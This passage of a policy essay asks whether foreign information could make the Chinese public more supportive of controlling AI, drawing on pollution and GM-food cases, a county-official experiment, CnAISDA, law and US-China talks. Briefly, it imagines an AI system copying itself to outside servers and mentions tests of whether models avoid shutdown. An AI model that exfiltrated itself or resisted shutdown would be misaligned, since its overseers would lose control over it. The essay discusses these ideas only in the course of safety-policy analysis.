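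Official reassurance did not work well. The agriculture ministry said that 20 years of commercial growing had produced no substantiated evidence of harm. Only 12 percent of respondents regarded this statement as authoritative, while 77 percent said that evidence could still emerge later. Yet 47 percent supported using the same technology to make medicines, and only 13 percent opposed it. Most people had not rejected genetic engineering altogether. They may have been more willing to accept an uncertain risk when they could see the benefit.

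Chinese public opinion can therefore turn against a technology that the government promotes, and stay opposed for years. In the experiments on human rights, suspicion of foreigners led people to reject an American warning, but with modified food it gave some people another reason to fear the technology.

A campaigner could not easily use this suspicion to make people more careful about AI. Someone in China who sees AI as an American weapon might fear ChatGPT and want stronger Chinese models as a defence. Fear is also a poor measure of whether information has worked. In 2016 the US National Academies found no substantiated evidence that the genetically modified crops on sale were riskier for human health than ordinary ones, so much of the alarm about them was probably misplaced.

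### How AI compares

| Question | Air pollution | Climate change | Modified food | Losing control of AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can people see the harm? | Yes, but many thought it was fog | Partly, in droughts for example | No established harm to see | Rarely, in a few incidents |
| Can people in China check the claims? | Yes, with a monitor | Scientists can | Scientists can, but few people trust them on this | They can test today's models, but not future ones |
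| Does the state feel threatened? | At first, because the readings contradicted its own | At first, by limits on growth | Somewhat, because distrust hurt a policy it favoured | More by foreign campaigns and calls to slow down than by the idea itself |
| Would a rival gain from restraint? | Hardly | Some people thought so | Suspicion fell on the technology, not on restraint | Yes, if China alone held back |

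Three cases cannot show which of these features matters most, because the cases differ in several ways at once. They are also well known partly because something changed, so the comparison would miss foreign warnings that nobody in China noticed.

The air pollution case still suggests that people need a trusted source to identify a harm, even when they can see it. An AI accident could be just as easy to misread. If a Chinese company's system copied itself to outside servers, users might notice only a slow app, and the company could blame a technical fault. A foreign expert who explained the incident correctly might reach only a few specialists, as the embassy did, but those specialists could demand an official investigation.

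A foreign group's best opportunity is probably to publish findings that local people can check for themselves. The embassy's readings were hard to dismiss because anyone with the right instrument could take their own. A foreign laboratory could likewise publish a test of whether AI models try to avoid being shut down, and Chinese researchers could run it on Chinese models without having to trust the laboratory's motives. But a test of today's models can't settle what much more capable ones would do, so some of the argument would still depend on judgement.

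The biggest difference between AI and air pollution is that a Chinese pause in AI development might give the United States an advantage, whereas cleaner air in Beijing gave it no obvious one. Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, judged that Beijing's concerns about AI safety had risen but were still linked to geopolitical competition. In this respect, AI looks more like climate change did when commentators were warning of a low-carbon conspiracy.

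Climate policy became easier to accept once it also helped sell solar panels and electric cars. Chinese companies could perhaps also profit from more reliable AI or better monitoring tools, but they would earn nothing from delaying a larger model. Foreign information may therefore do more to increase support for controlling AI than for slowing it down. Far more of the students surveyed in Beijing in 2024 supported regulation than a pause.

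## Whether public attitudes affect AI policy, and what this means for agreements between states

The Chinese public does not vote on AI policy. If foreign information increased public support for controlling AI, that support would help bring about an international agreement only if officials had some other reason to respond to public opinion.

Public attitudes sometimes affect policy. Officials in a one-party state fear unrest, and junior ones also fear looking incompetent to their superiors. In late November 2022, people in several Chinese cities protested against COVID-19 restrictions, and within weeks the government dropped most of them. But the restrictions were also expensive and no longer stopped the virus, so the protests may only have sped up a decision that was already coming. Separating the effect of public pressure from officials' other reasons for acting requires an experiment.

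### Requests to 2,103 county governments

*Sources of Authoritarian Responsiveness* (Chen, Pan and Xu, 2016) tested what makes Chinese officials answer the public. Most county governments have websites where residents can post requests, and the researchers managed to post on 2,103 of them. They wrote every post as the same invented man. He and his wife had lost their jobs, his mother was ill and his son had school fees to pay. A neighbourhood committee had told him he was not eligible for Dibao, a cash benefit for poor households, and he asked the county's leaders for help.

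The researchers decided at random whether to add a threat or a claim of loyalty:

| Added to the request | Posts | Got a reply | Got a reply that anyone could read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 519 | 32% | 21% |
| Neighbours had the same problem, and they would see "what we can do together" | 525 | 42% | Over 31% |
| He would have to report the problem to higher officials | 531 | 40% | 26% |
| He was a long-standing Communist Party member | 528 | 36% | 25% |

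The differences in reply rates from the plain request have a margin of error of about 6 percentage points. Both threats therefore made officials more likely to reply, while Party membership may have made no difference. The hint of joint action also had the largest effect on public replies, perhaps because officials wanted to calm the neighbours too.

Replying to a citizen is a much smaller step than changing policy. The man was asking about an existing benefit, and the researchers expected officials only to write back. County officials cannot decide how large a model a company in Hangzhou may train. The experiment is also more than ten years old, and the government has since become less tolerant of organised pressure.

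Some complaints about AI do resemble the request for Dibao. A taxi driver who loses work to driverless cars, or a pensioner cheated by a scammer using a cloned voice, has a personal problem that a local office could help with. Someone who fears that humans will lose control of advanced AI doesn't have a personal problem of this kind, and it isn't obvious which office they would write to.

The most effective sentence in the experiment hinted at collective action, which is what Chinese censors try hardest to prevent. Foreign involvement would make such a hint even riskier. An official who learned that a foreign group had encouraged the neighbours to organise would probably call the police instead of explaining the benefit.

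### Quiet without consent

Americans protest against data centres, sue chatbot companies and lobby for AI laws. Very little of this happens in China, and surveys find far more optimism about AI there. Wang (2026) argues in *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate* that this lack of resistance is due more to state control than to public consent.

Wang, a human rights researcher, gives examples of how China censors critics. Lao Dongyan, a law professor at Tsinghua University, objected to facial recognition in Beijing's subway in 2019 and later to a proposed national online ID system. After the later criticism, the authorities deleted her posts and suspended her account, and state media attacked her. Censors have also removed articles asking whether China is becoming an "AI island" cut off from the rest of the world.

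People can still complain about some things, such as scams and lost jobs, especially if they frame the complaint as being about responsible governance. A Chinese court recently ruled it illegal for a company to fire a man because AI had taken over his job, and people discussed the case widely. The government also restricts products it considers harmful, such as chatbots designed to make users emotionally dependent. But it decides when and how to act. Since 2012 it has crushed independent organisations, imprisoned human rights lawyers and silenced labour activists, so no group is left that could turn private worry into steady public pressure.

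Wang shows that silence is poor evidence of approval, but it is equally poor evidence of hidden opposition, because people who were content with AI would be just as quiet. Her clearest examples also concern surveillance, where critics challenge the state's power. People in China can probably discuss the risk of losing control of AI more safely.

They still cannot organise around it, and that matters more for national policy than for local requests. One man could get a reply about Dibao by mentioning his neighbours. To influence rules on advanced AI, people would have to read drafts, find experts, compare incidents across provinces and continue this work for years. Environmental activists did something like this over air pollution, but they had a freedom to operate that few groups have now.

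Chinese companies are unlikely to fill the gap. Wang describes how the authorities barred executives of Manus, an AI company, from leaving the country while investigating its sale to Meta, and eventually blocked the sale. Executives who saw this happen have good reason not to campaign on AI policy.

Wang expects American officials to negotiate under pressure from open debate at home, and Chinese officials to present a single position. An agreement could be easier to reach because China's leaders would not have to win over a hostile legislature. They might also find it easier to abandon the agreement later, since nobody in China could openly object.

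### The route through experts

Most foreign ideas that reach Chinese policymakers come through people the policymakers already consult. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American research institute, has traced this process in China's early AI regulations. In his account, scholars, think-tank researchers and journalists follow foreign debates, adapt ideas from them to Chinese concerns and pass these to ministries.

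Alarm about deepfakes, for example, began in the United States. Chinese experts took it up, and in 2022 China regulated the technology under the more neutral name "deep synthesis". Domestic journalism can matter too. In 2020 the Chinese magazine *Renwu* investigated how delivery apps pushed riders to take risks, and its report angered many readers. China's later rules on recommendation algorithms required platforms to protect workers' rights. The Party mainly wanted those rules to control what people saw online, so the journalists and scholars added to a project that already had official support.

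The China AI Safety and Development Association, or CnAISDA, is the best example involving loss of control. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, describe how it came about:

- In May 2023, leading Chinese academics signed an international statement on the risk of extinction from AI.
- In November 2023, China attended the Bletchley summit, where Britain and the United States announced the first government AI safety institutes.
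- In June 2024, after remarks by the American-based researcher Max Tegmark at a conference in Beijing, several Chinese panellists spoke warmly of having such an institute in China.
- In July 2024, the Party leadership adopted the goal of a system for supervising AI safety, though it did not say which risks it meant.
- In February 2025, after months in which rival groups seemed to be bidding for the role, CnAISDA made its debut at a summit in Paris.

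The association is a network of existing institutions centred on Tsinghua University. The people behind it include the computer scientist Andrew Yao, the government adviser Xue Lan and Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs.

#### Influence and mere contact

The May 2023 statement and the trip to Bletchley show only that contact took place. Scientists can sign a letter abroad without changing anything at home, and some of the Chinese signatories had already worried about AI for years by then.

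CnAISDA's creation is evidence of foreign influence. No country had a government AI safety institute before November 2023, and 15 months later China had a body that its founders called the Chinese version of one. That timing is hard to explain without the foreign example. Chinese companies also adapted a foreign idea. After AI developers at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 promised to set risk thresholds for their models, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed commitments drawn up by a Chinese industry alliance.

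The influence on policy is less certain. In April 2025, an official account of a Politburo study session warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges" from AI and called for monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response. Singer and colleagues think CnAISDA's experts may have contributed to this shift, but officials had other reasons to worry, including DeepSeek's rapid progress at home.

CnAISDA also seemed to have little capacity when Singer and colleagues wrote about it. It had no visible staff or budget and did not test models, whereas the British institute started with about £50 million a year and over 100 staff. CnAISDA's website was only in English, and its name puts "safety" before "development" in English but after it in Chinese. Singer and colleagues suspect that the Chinese government backed it mainly to be represented in international discussions. Foreign scientists helped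 to shape CnAISDA, but nobody has shown that it made a Chinese model safer.

### What international law allows

Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a UN treaty, protects the freedom to seek, receive and impart information "regardless of frontiers". A reader in Moscow therefore has as much right to read a foreign article as its author has to publish it. Governments may restrict this right by law where necessary, for example to protect national security or public order. The UN committee that oversees the treaty says such restrictions should generally target specific content, so blocking whole websites is hard to justify.

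Russia and Iran are parties to the treaty. China signed it in 1998 but has never ratified it, so Article 19 is not a treaty obligation for China. The legal case is therefore weakest in the country that matters most for an AI agreement. The article also protects people, and does not give a foreign government its own right to run a campaign.

Governments must also obey the rule against intervention in other countries' affairs. In a 1986 case that Nicaragua brought against the United States, the International Court of Justice explained that intervention is unlawful if it concerns something a state may decide for itself, such as its foreign policy, and uses coercion. States may largely decide their own AI policy, so the legal question is usually whether the foreign government coerced anyone.

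An open argument does not coerce its readers, because they can reject it. Covert persuasion is harder to classify because it deceives readers about who is speaking. Deception is not normally coercion, but some lawyers think large-scale deception could take away a population's free choice. China and Russia tend to read the rule against intervention more broadly than Western governments do. In a 1981 declaration, the UN General Assembly called on states to refrain from "hostile propaganda" meant to interfere in another country, but the declaration is not binding and most Western governments voted against it.

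For people inside China, domestic law is a more immediate danger. Since 2017, foreign non-governmental organisations have had to register with the police, or get approval for temporary work, before operating there. A Chinese researcher who helps an unregistered foreign group with a public campaign could get into trouble even if international law allows the campaign.

#### The broadcasting convention of 1936

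Governments have tried to limit cross-border persuasion by treaty before. In 1936, countries meeting in Geneva signed a convention on broadcasting in the cause of peace, sponsored by the League of Nations. Its members promised to stop broadcasts that incited people to war or to acts against another member's internal order. They also had to stop and correct harmful statements about other countries that the broadcaster knew or should have known were false.

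The convention failed where countries most needed it. Germany, Italy and Japan stayed out, as did the United States. Britain joined, but the convention did not protect Italy's rulers from Radio Londra because Italy had not joined. The Soviet Union ratified it in 1983, around the time that Britain, France and several others withdrew.

The ban on incitement to disorder shows why open and closed societies find it hard to agree on such rules. A government that treats any protest as disorder could say that a truthful report of one protest incites others. An AI agreement that banned "harmful foreign information" would have the same problem. A ban on pretending to be local people would be easier to define, because no one would have to judge whether the message was true or dangerous.

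### Four options for foreign actors

A foreign government or campaign group could exchange research openly, campaign openly, campaign covertly, or support an agreement to limit AI-run persuasion. The table's ratings of these options are judgements, because nobody has measured their effects for AI.

| Option | Expected effect | Risk to local advocates | Risk of imitation by rivals | Effect on trust in talks |
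|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open scientific exchange | Reaches few people, some of whom advise officials | Low to moderate | Harmless, since copying would help | Positive |
| Open public campaign | Small change in opinion, with possible backlash | Moderate | High, but audiences can see the sender | Slightly negative, more so if a government pays |
| Covert campaign | Small | High | High, and rivals already do it | Negative if exposed |
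| Mutual restraint on AI-run persuasion | None on opinion about AI | Reduces it | Reduces it if both sides comply | Positive if both comply |

#### Open scientific exchange

Scientific exchange suits the way Chinese leaders seem to think about AI. In Thompson (2026), *How China Thinks About AI*, Sheehan says that Americans fit every new incident into a story about approaching superhuman AI, while China's leaders judge new evidence "without the conclusion in mind". If Sheehan is right, a test result that Chinese scientists can repeat should persuade those leaders more than a forecast would.

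Public debate in China also leaves some room for this. In November 2026, the Chinese business magazine Caixin published an article in Chinese by Gilad Abiri. *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) proposed that China and the United States next discuss what developers must do before they release a system, which is close to what many foreign safety researchers want.

Exchange has drawbacks. The United States has put one of CnAISDA's members, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, on a trade blacklist, and American officials worry that joint work on safety could also make Chinese models more capable. In Thompson's article, the economist Martin Chorzempa says that Chinese companies see themselves as fast followers and expect to "piggyback" on American work on alignment and security. Sharing safety methods might therefore make Chinese models safer while giving their developers less reason to do safety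 research themselves.

Contact with foreigners can also make a Chinese scientist look suspect if relations worsen. The risk is lower than in a public campaign because scientists already work across borders and the government has approved some of these contacts. Researchers in other countries can also act as hosts. Singapore, for example, has worked with the Beijing academy on testing AI systems for weaknesses.

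#### Open public campaigns

An open campaign lets people judge the sender's motives and is clearly easier to defend legally than a covert one. Its effect is likely to be small, as the estimates for an emailed video suggested. Prominent criticism of China could also cause a backlash.

Local advocates may suffer for foreign persuasion even if they had nothing to do with it. This has happened in the United States, where opponents of data centres have had to answer claims that China is behind them. Guancha's *美国国内掀起反AI中心浪潮，特朗普污蔑：中国背后捣鬼* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes a lawsuit by two non-profit groups in Utah. They say that the investor Kevin O'Leary, who wants to build a huge data centre in the state, falsely called them agents of China on Fox News. The Utah groups could sue, but a Chinese group that officials accused of being foreign agents would have no comparable protection.

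A campaign can reduce this risk by addressing every country that builds advanced AI and by quoting Chinese scientists who have already spoken publicly. It should not name or fund private individuals in China without their agreement. Even then, a government-funded campaign would tend to look like an attempt to slow a competitor.

#### Covert campaigns

Chinese covert campaigns about American AI give a good idea of what American covert campaigns about Chinese AI might achieve. In June 2026, OpenAI banned two groups of ChatGPT accounts that probably came from China. One produced comments and images blaming data centres for higher electricity bills. OpenAI reported in *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) that it found no evidence that the material spread meaningfully beyond the operation's own activity.

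*China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* (Walker, 2026) reports that in August the social network X identified about 200,000 accounts suspected of involvement in Chinese influence operations, and that only about 200 of them were posting about American AI and energy. In a University of Pennsylvania survey that month, 61 percent of Americans opposed new data centres in their area, up 12 points since the spring.

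Masley (2026), in *I'm very skeptical that China has played a meaningful role*, reviews the evidence that the campaigns caused the change in opinion and finds it weak, although the two happened at the same time. Residents have their own reasons to object, such as electricity prices, water use and noise, and a few hundred accounts could hardly have caused a national shift.

The campaigns still gave powerful people a reason to dismiss real opponents. In August, President Trump told Fox News that China was a major cause of the opposition. A House committee had already asked the FBI to brief it on foreign influence. A covert foreign campaign in China could give officials there a similar reason to dismiss worried Chinese scientists, with much worse consequences for the scientists.

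A simple calculation shows how the risk of exposure can outweigh a small gain. Suppose a covert campaign raises the chance of an AI agreement by 0.5 percentage points, and exposure would lower it by 5 points. If the chance of exposure is 30 percent, the expected change is:

0.5 − 0.30 × 5 = −1.0 percentage points

The campaign would do more harm than good unless the chance of exposure were below 10 percent. These numbers are invented, and exposure might do less damage than assumed here. Prokerala's *Trump dismisses concerns on China backing opposition to data centre projects* (2026) reports that when a reporter asked Trump in June about Chinese backing for opponents of data centres, he said he was not worried, adding, "they do things to us, and we do things to them". The two governments expanded their AI talks in September. But even if exposure lowered the chance of an agreement by only 2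 percentage points, the campaign would need to keep the risk of exposure below 25 percent, which would be hard for an operation that has to contact thousands of strangers.

#### Mutual restraint

Two governments could promise not to use AI-run false identities to address each other's populations, and to label any chatbot or news site they fund. Such an agreement would not restrict open broadcasting, journalism or scientific exchange, and it would make it a little harder to accuse local advocates of working for a foreign power.

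Compliance with an agreement would be difficult to verify. OpenAI could say only that the accounts it banned probably came from China, and Masley thinks the people behind such accounts often act in ways that make it unlikely the Communist Party is directing them. If a government can blame a private contractor, the other side cannot easily prove a violation. The companies that run chatbots and social networks could share evidence with both governments, but the Chinese government would be unlikely to regard OpenAI or X as neutral.

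China and the United States have made a narrow promise of this kind before. In 2015 they agreed not to use hacking to steal trade secrets for their own companies. Security firms saw fewer Chinese intrusions for a while, but American officials later accused China of breaking the promise. A similar deal on persuasion might reduce it for a few years without ending it.

Both sides would also have to give something up. American officials might want to keep covert tools for a crisis, and Chinese officials would probably ask for limits on open foreign broadcasting as well. The United States could not easily accept those limits, because its constitution protects private speech.

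### Persuasion in the talks of autumn 2026

The American and Chinese governments agreed to hold talks on AI when Trump visited China in May 2026, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). At a summit in Washington in September, they added a channel for communicating about AI incidents and scheduled the next exchange for November. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements on AI, which are nearly identical except that the American one calls the technology "super intelligence", a term Trump prefers.

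Both passages refer only to "risks and benefits" and "incidents", without mentioning persuasion, propaganda or influence operations. Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel. A runaway AI system seems an obvious candidate. A network of AI-run accounts spreading false news of an accident might also qualify, particularly if it caused a panic, but the published wording does not settle this.

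The subject may come up anyway, because the two governments mean different things by safety. Wang argues that ideological control is a core part of what Beijing calls "AI safety". In its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, China's government opposed using AI to manipulate public opinion or interfere in other countries' internal affairs. Chinese negotiators could therefore present limits on foreign chatbots as a safety measure. American negotiators thinking only of runaway systems might agree to general language on "AI safety" that China could later cite to defend censorship.

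CnAISDA's launch document also covers persuasion, but its English and Chinese versions differ. The English supports joint efforts against "the manipulation of public opinion and disinformation", while the Chinese mentions only making and spreading false information. A broad reading of the English could cover an accurate foreign warning about AI, but no reasonable reading of the Chinese could. Anyone drafting an agreement would have to settle whether it covered only false information or also accurate messages meant to sway public opinion.

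For now, other subjects are likely to come first. According to an analysis from Fudan University, the AI talks will probably concentrate on export controls and the governance of models. The analysis cites a Reuters report that the two sides' trade negotiators were doing most of the coordination for the talks. Trust is also low. Asia Times reports that Chinese state media and commentators thought Washington wanted talks because it feared losing the AI race.

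In Shenzhen in November, Trump rejected global regulation of AI while Xi called for cooperation on safety (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). Xi's words do not commit China to much. But the most visible obstacle to a global agreement that week was Trump's opposition, which a campaign to make the Chinese public more worried about AI would not have removed.

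### Reaching the public or dealing with governments

Sheehan tells Thompson that the two countries really are in something like a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, though both would prefer that neither raced. The table gives one country's payoff, with invented numbers:

| This country | The other pauses | The other races |
|---|---|---|
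| Pauses | 3 | 1 |
| Races | 4 | 2 |

Each country gets one point more by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and get 2, though each would get 3 if both paused. Suppose an angry public takes 2 points off a government's score for racing. That government then does better by pausing, whatever the other does. But if only the American public is angry, the United States pauses and gets 1 while China races and gets 4. This is the best argument for trying to reach the Chinese public, because public pressure in open societies alone could leave them at a disadvantage, as their leaders know.

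The argument is weak because it assumes that public anger would make China's leaders lose close to 2 points. County officials may respond to a man who mentions his neighbours, but the national government has removed most of the groups that could penalise it for racing. With an agreement, China's leaders could lose the same 2 points by racing, whatever the public thought, if inspectors could detect it and the other country would respond by cutting off chips or trade.

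People who favour dealing with governments also point out that China's leaders have already asked for cooperation. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo by MIRI, an American group that campaigns against building superintelligence, collects their statements. In 2023 China's UN ambassador, Zhang Jun, said that people must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". In January 2025 Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang warned against "reckless competition among countries".

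The memo is one group's selection of quotations, and officials can make speeches without acting on them. It quotes the Global AI Governance Initiative's support for an international institution but omits the Initiative's passage on manipulating public opinion. Thompson reports that in a leaked transcript from May 2026, DeepSeek's founder appeared committed to building AI that matches human experts in every field. Still, negotiators can propose inspections or limits to test whether officials mean what they say, and could get an answer within months. A change in public attitudes might take a decade, if it happened at all.

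Dealing only with governments also has risks. Wang warns that treating the Chinese government's priorities as all of China's concerns would strengthen the system that silences everyone else. A Chinese worker may want protection from AI surveillance, which the government does not intend to negotiate. People also have a right to know about a danger that could kill them, whether or not their knowing changes policy.

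Public understanding might matter more once an agreement exists. The physicist Joseph Rotblat proposed that ordinary citizens should help enforce disarmament treaties by reporting violations. Inspectors might miss a secret training run, but the engineers who worked on it would know. In China, an engineer who told a foreign inspector could face prosecution for revealing state secrets, so an agreement would need a legal way to report violations, perhaps through a joint body that the Chinese government had accepted. Few engineers would report violations even then unless they understood why the limit on training existed and believed that American engineers faced the same limit.
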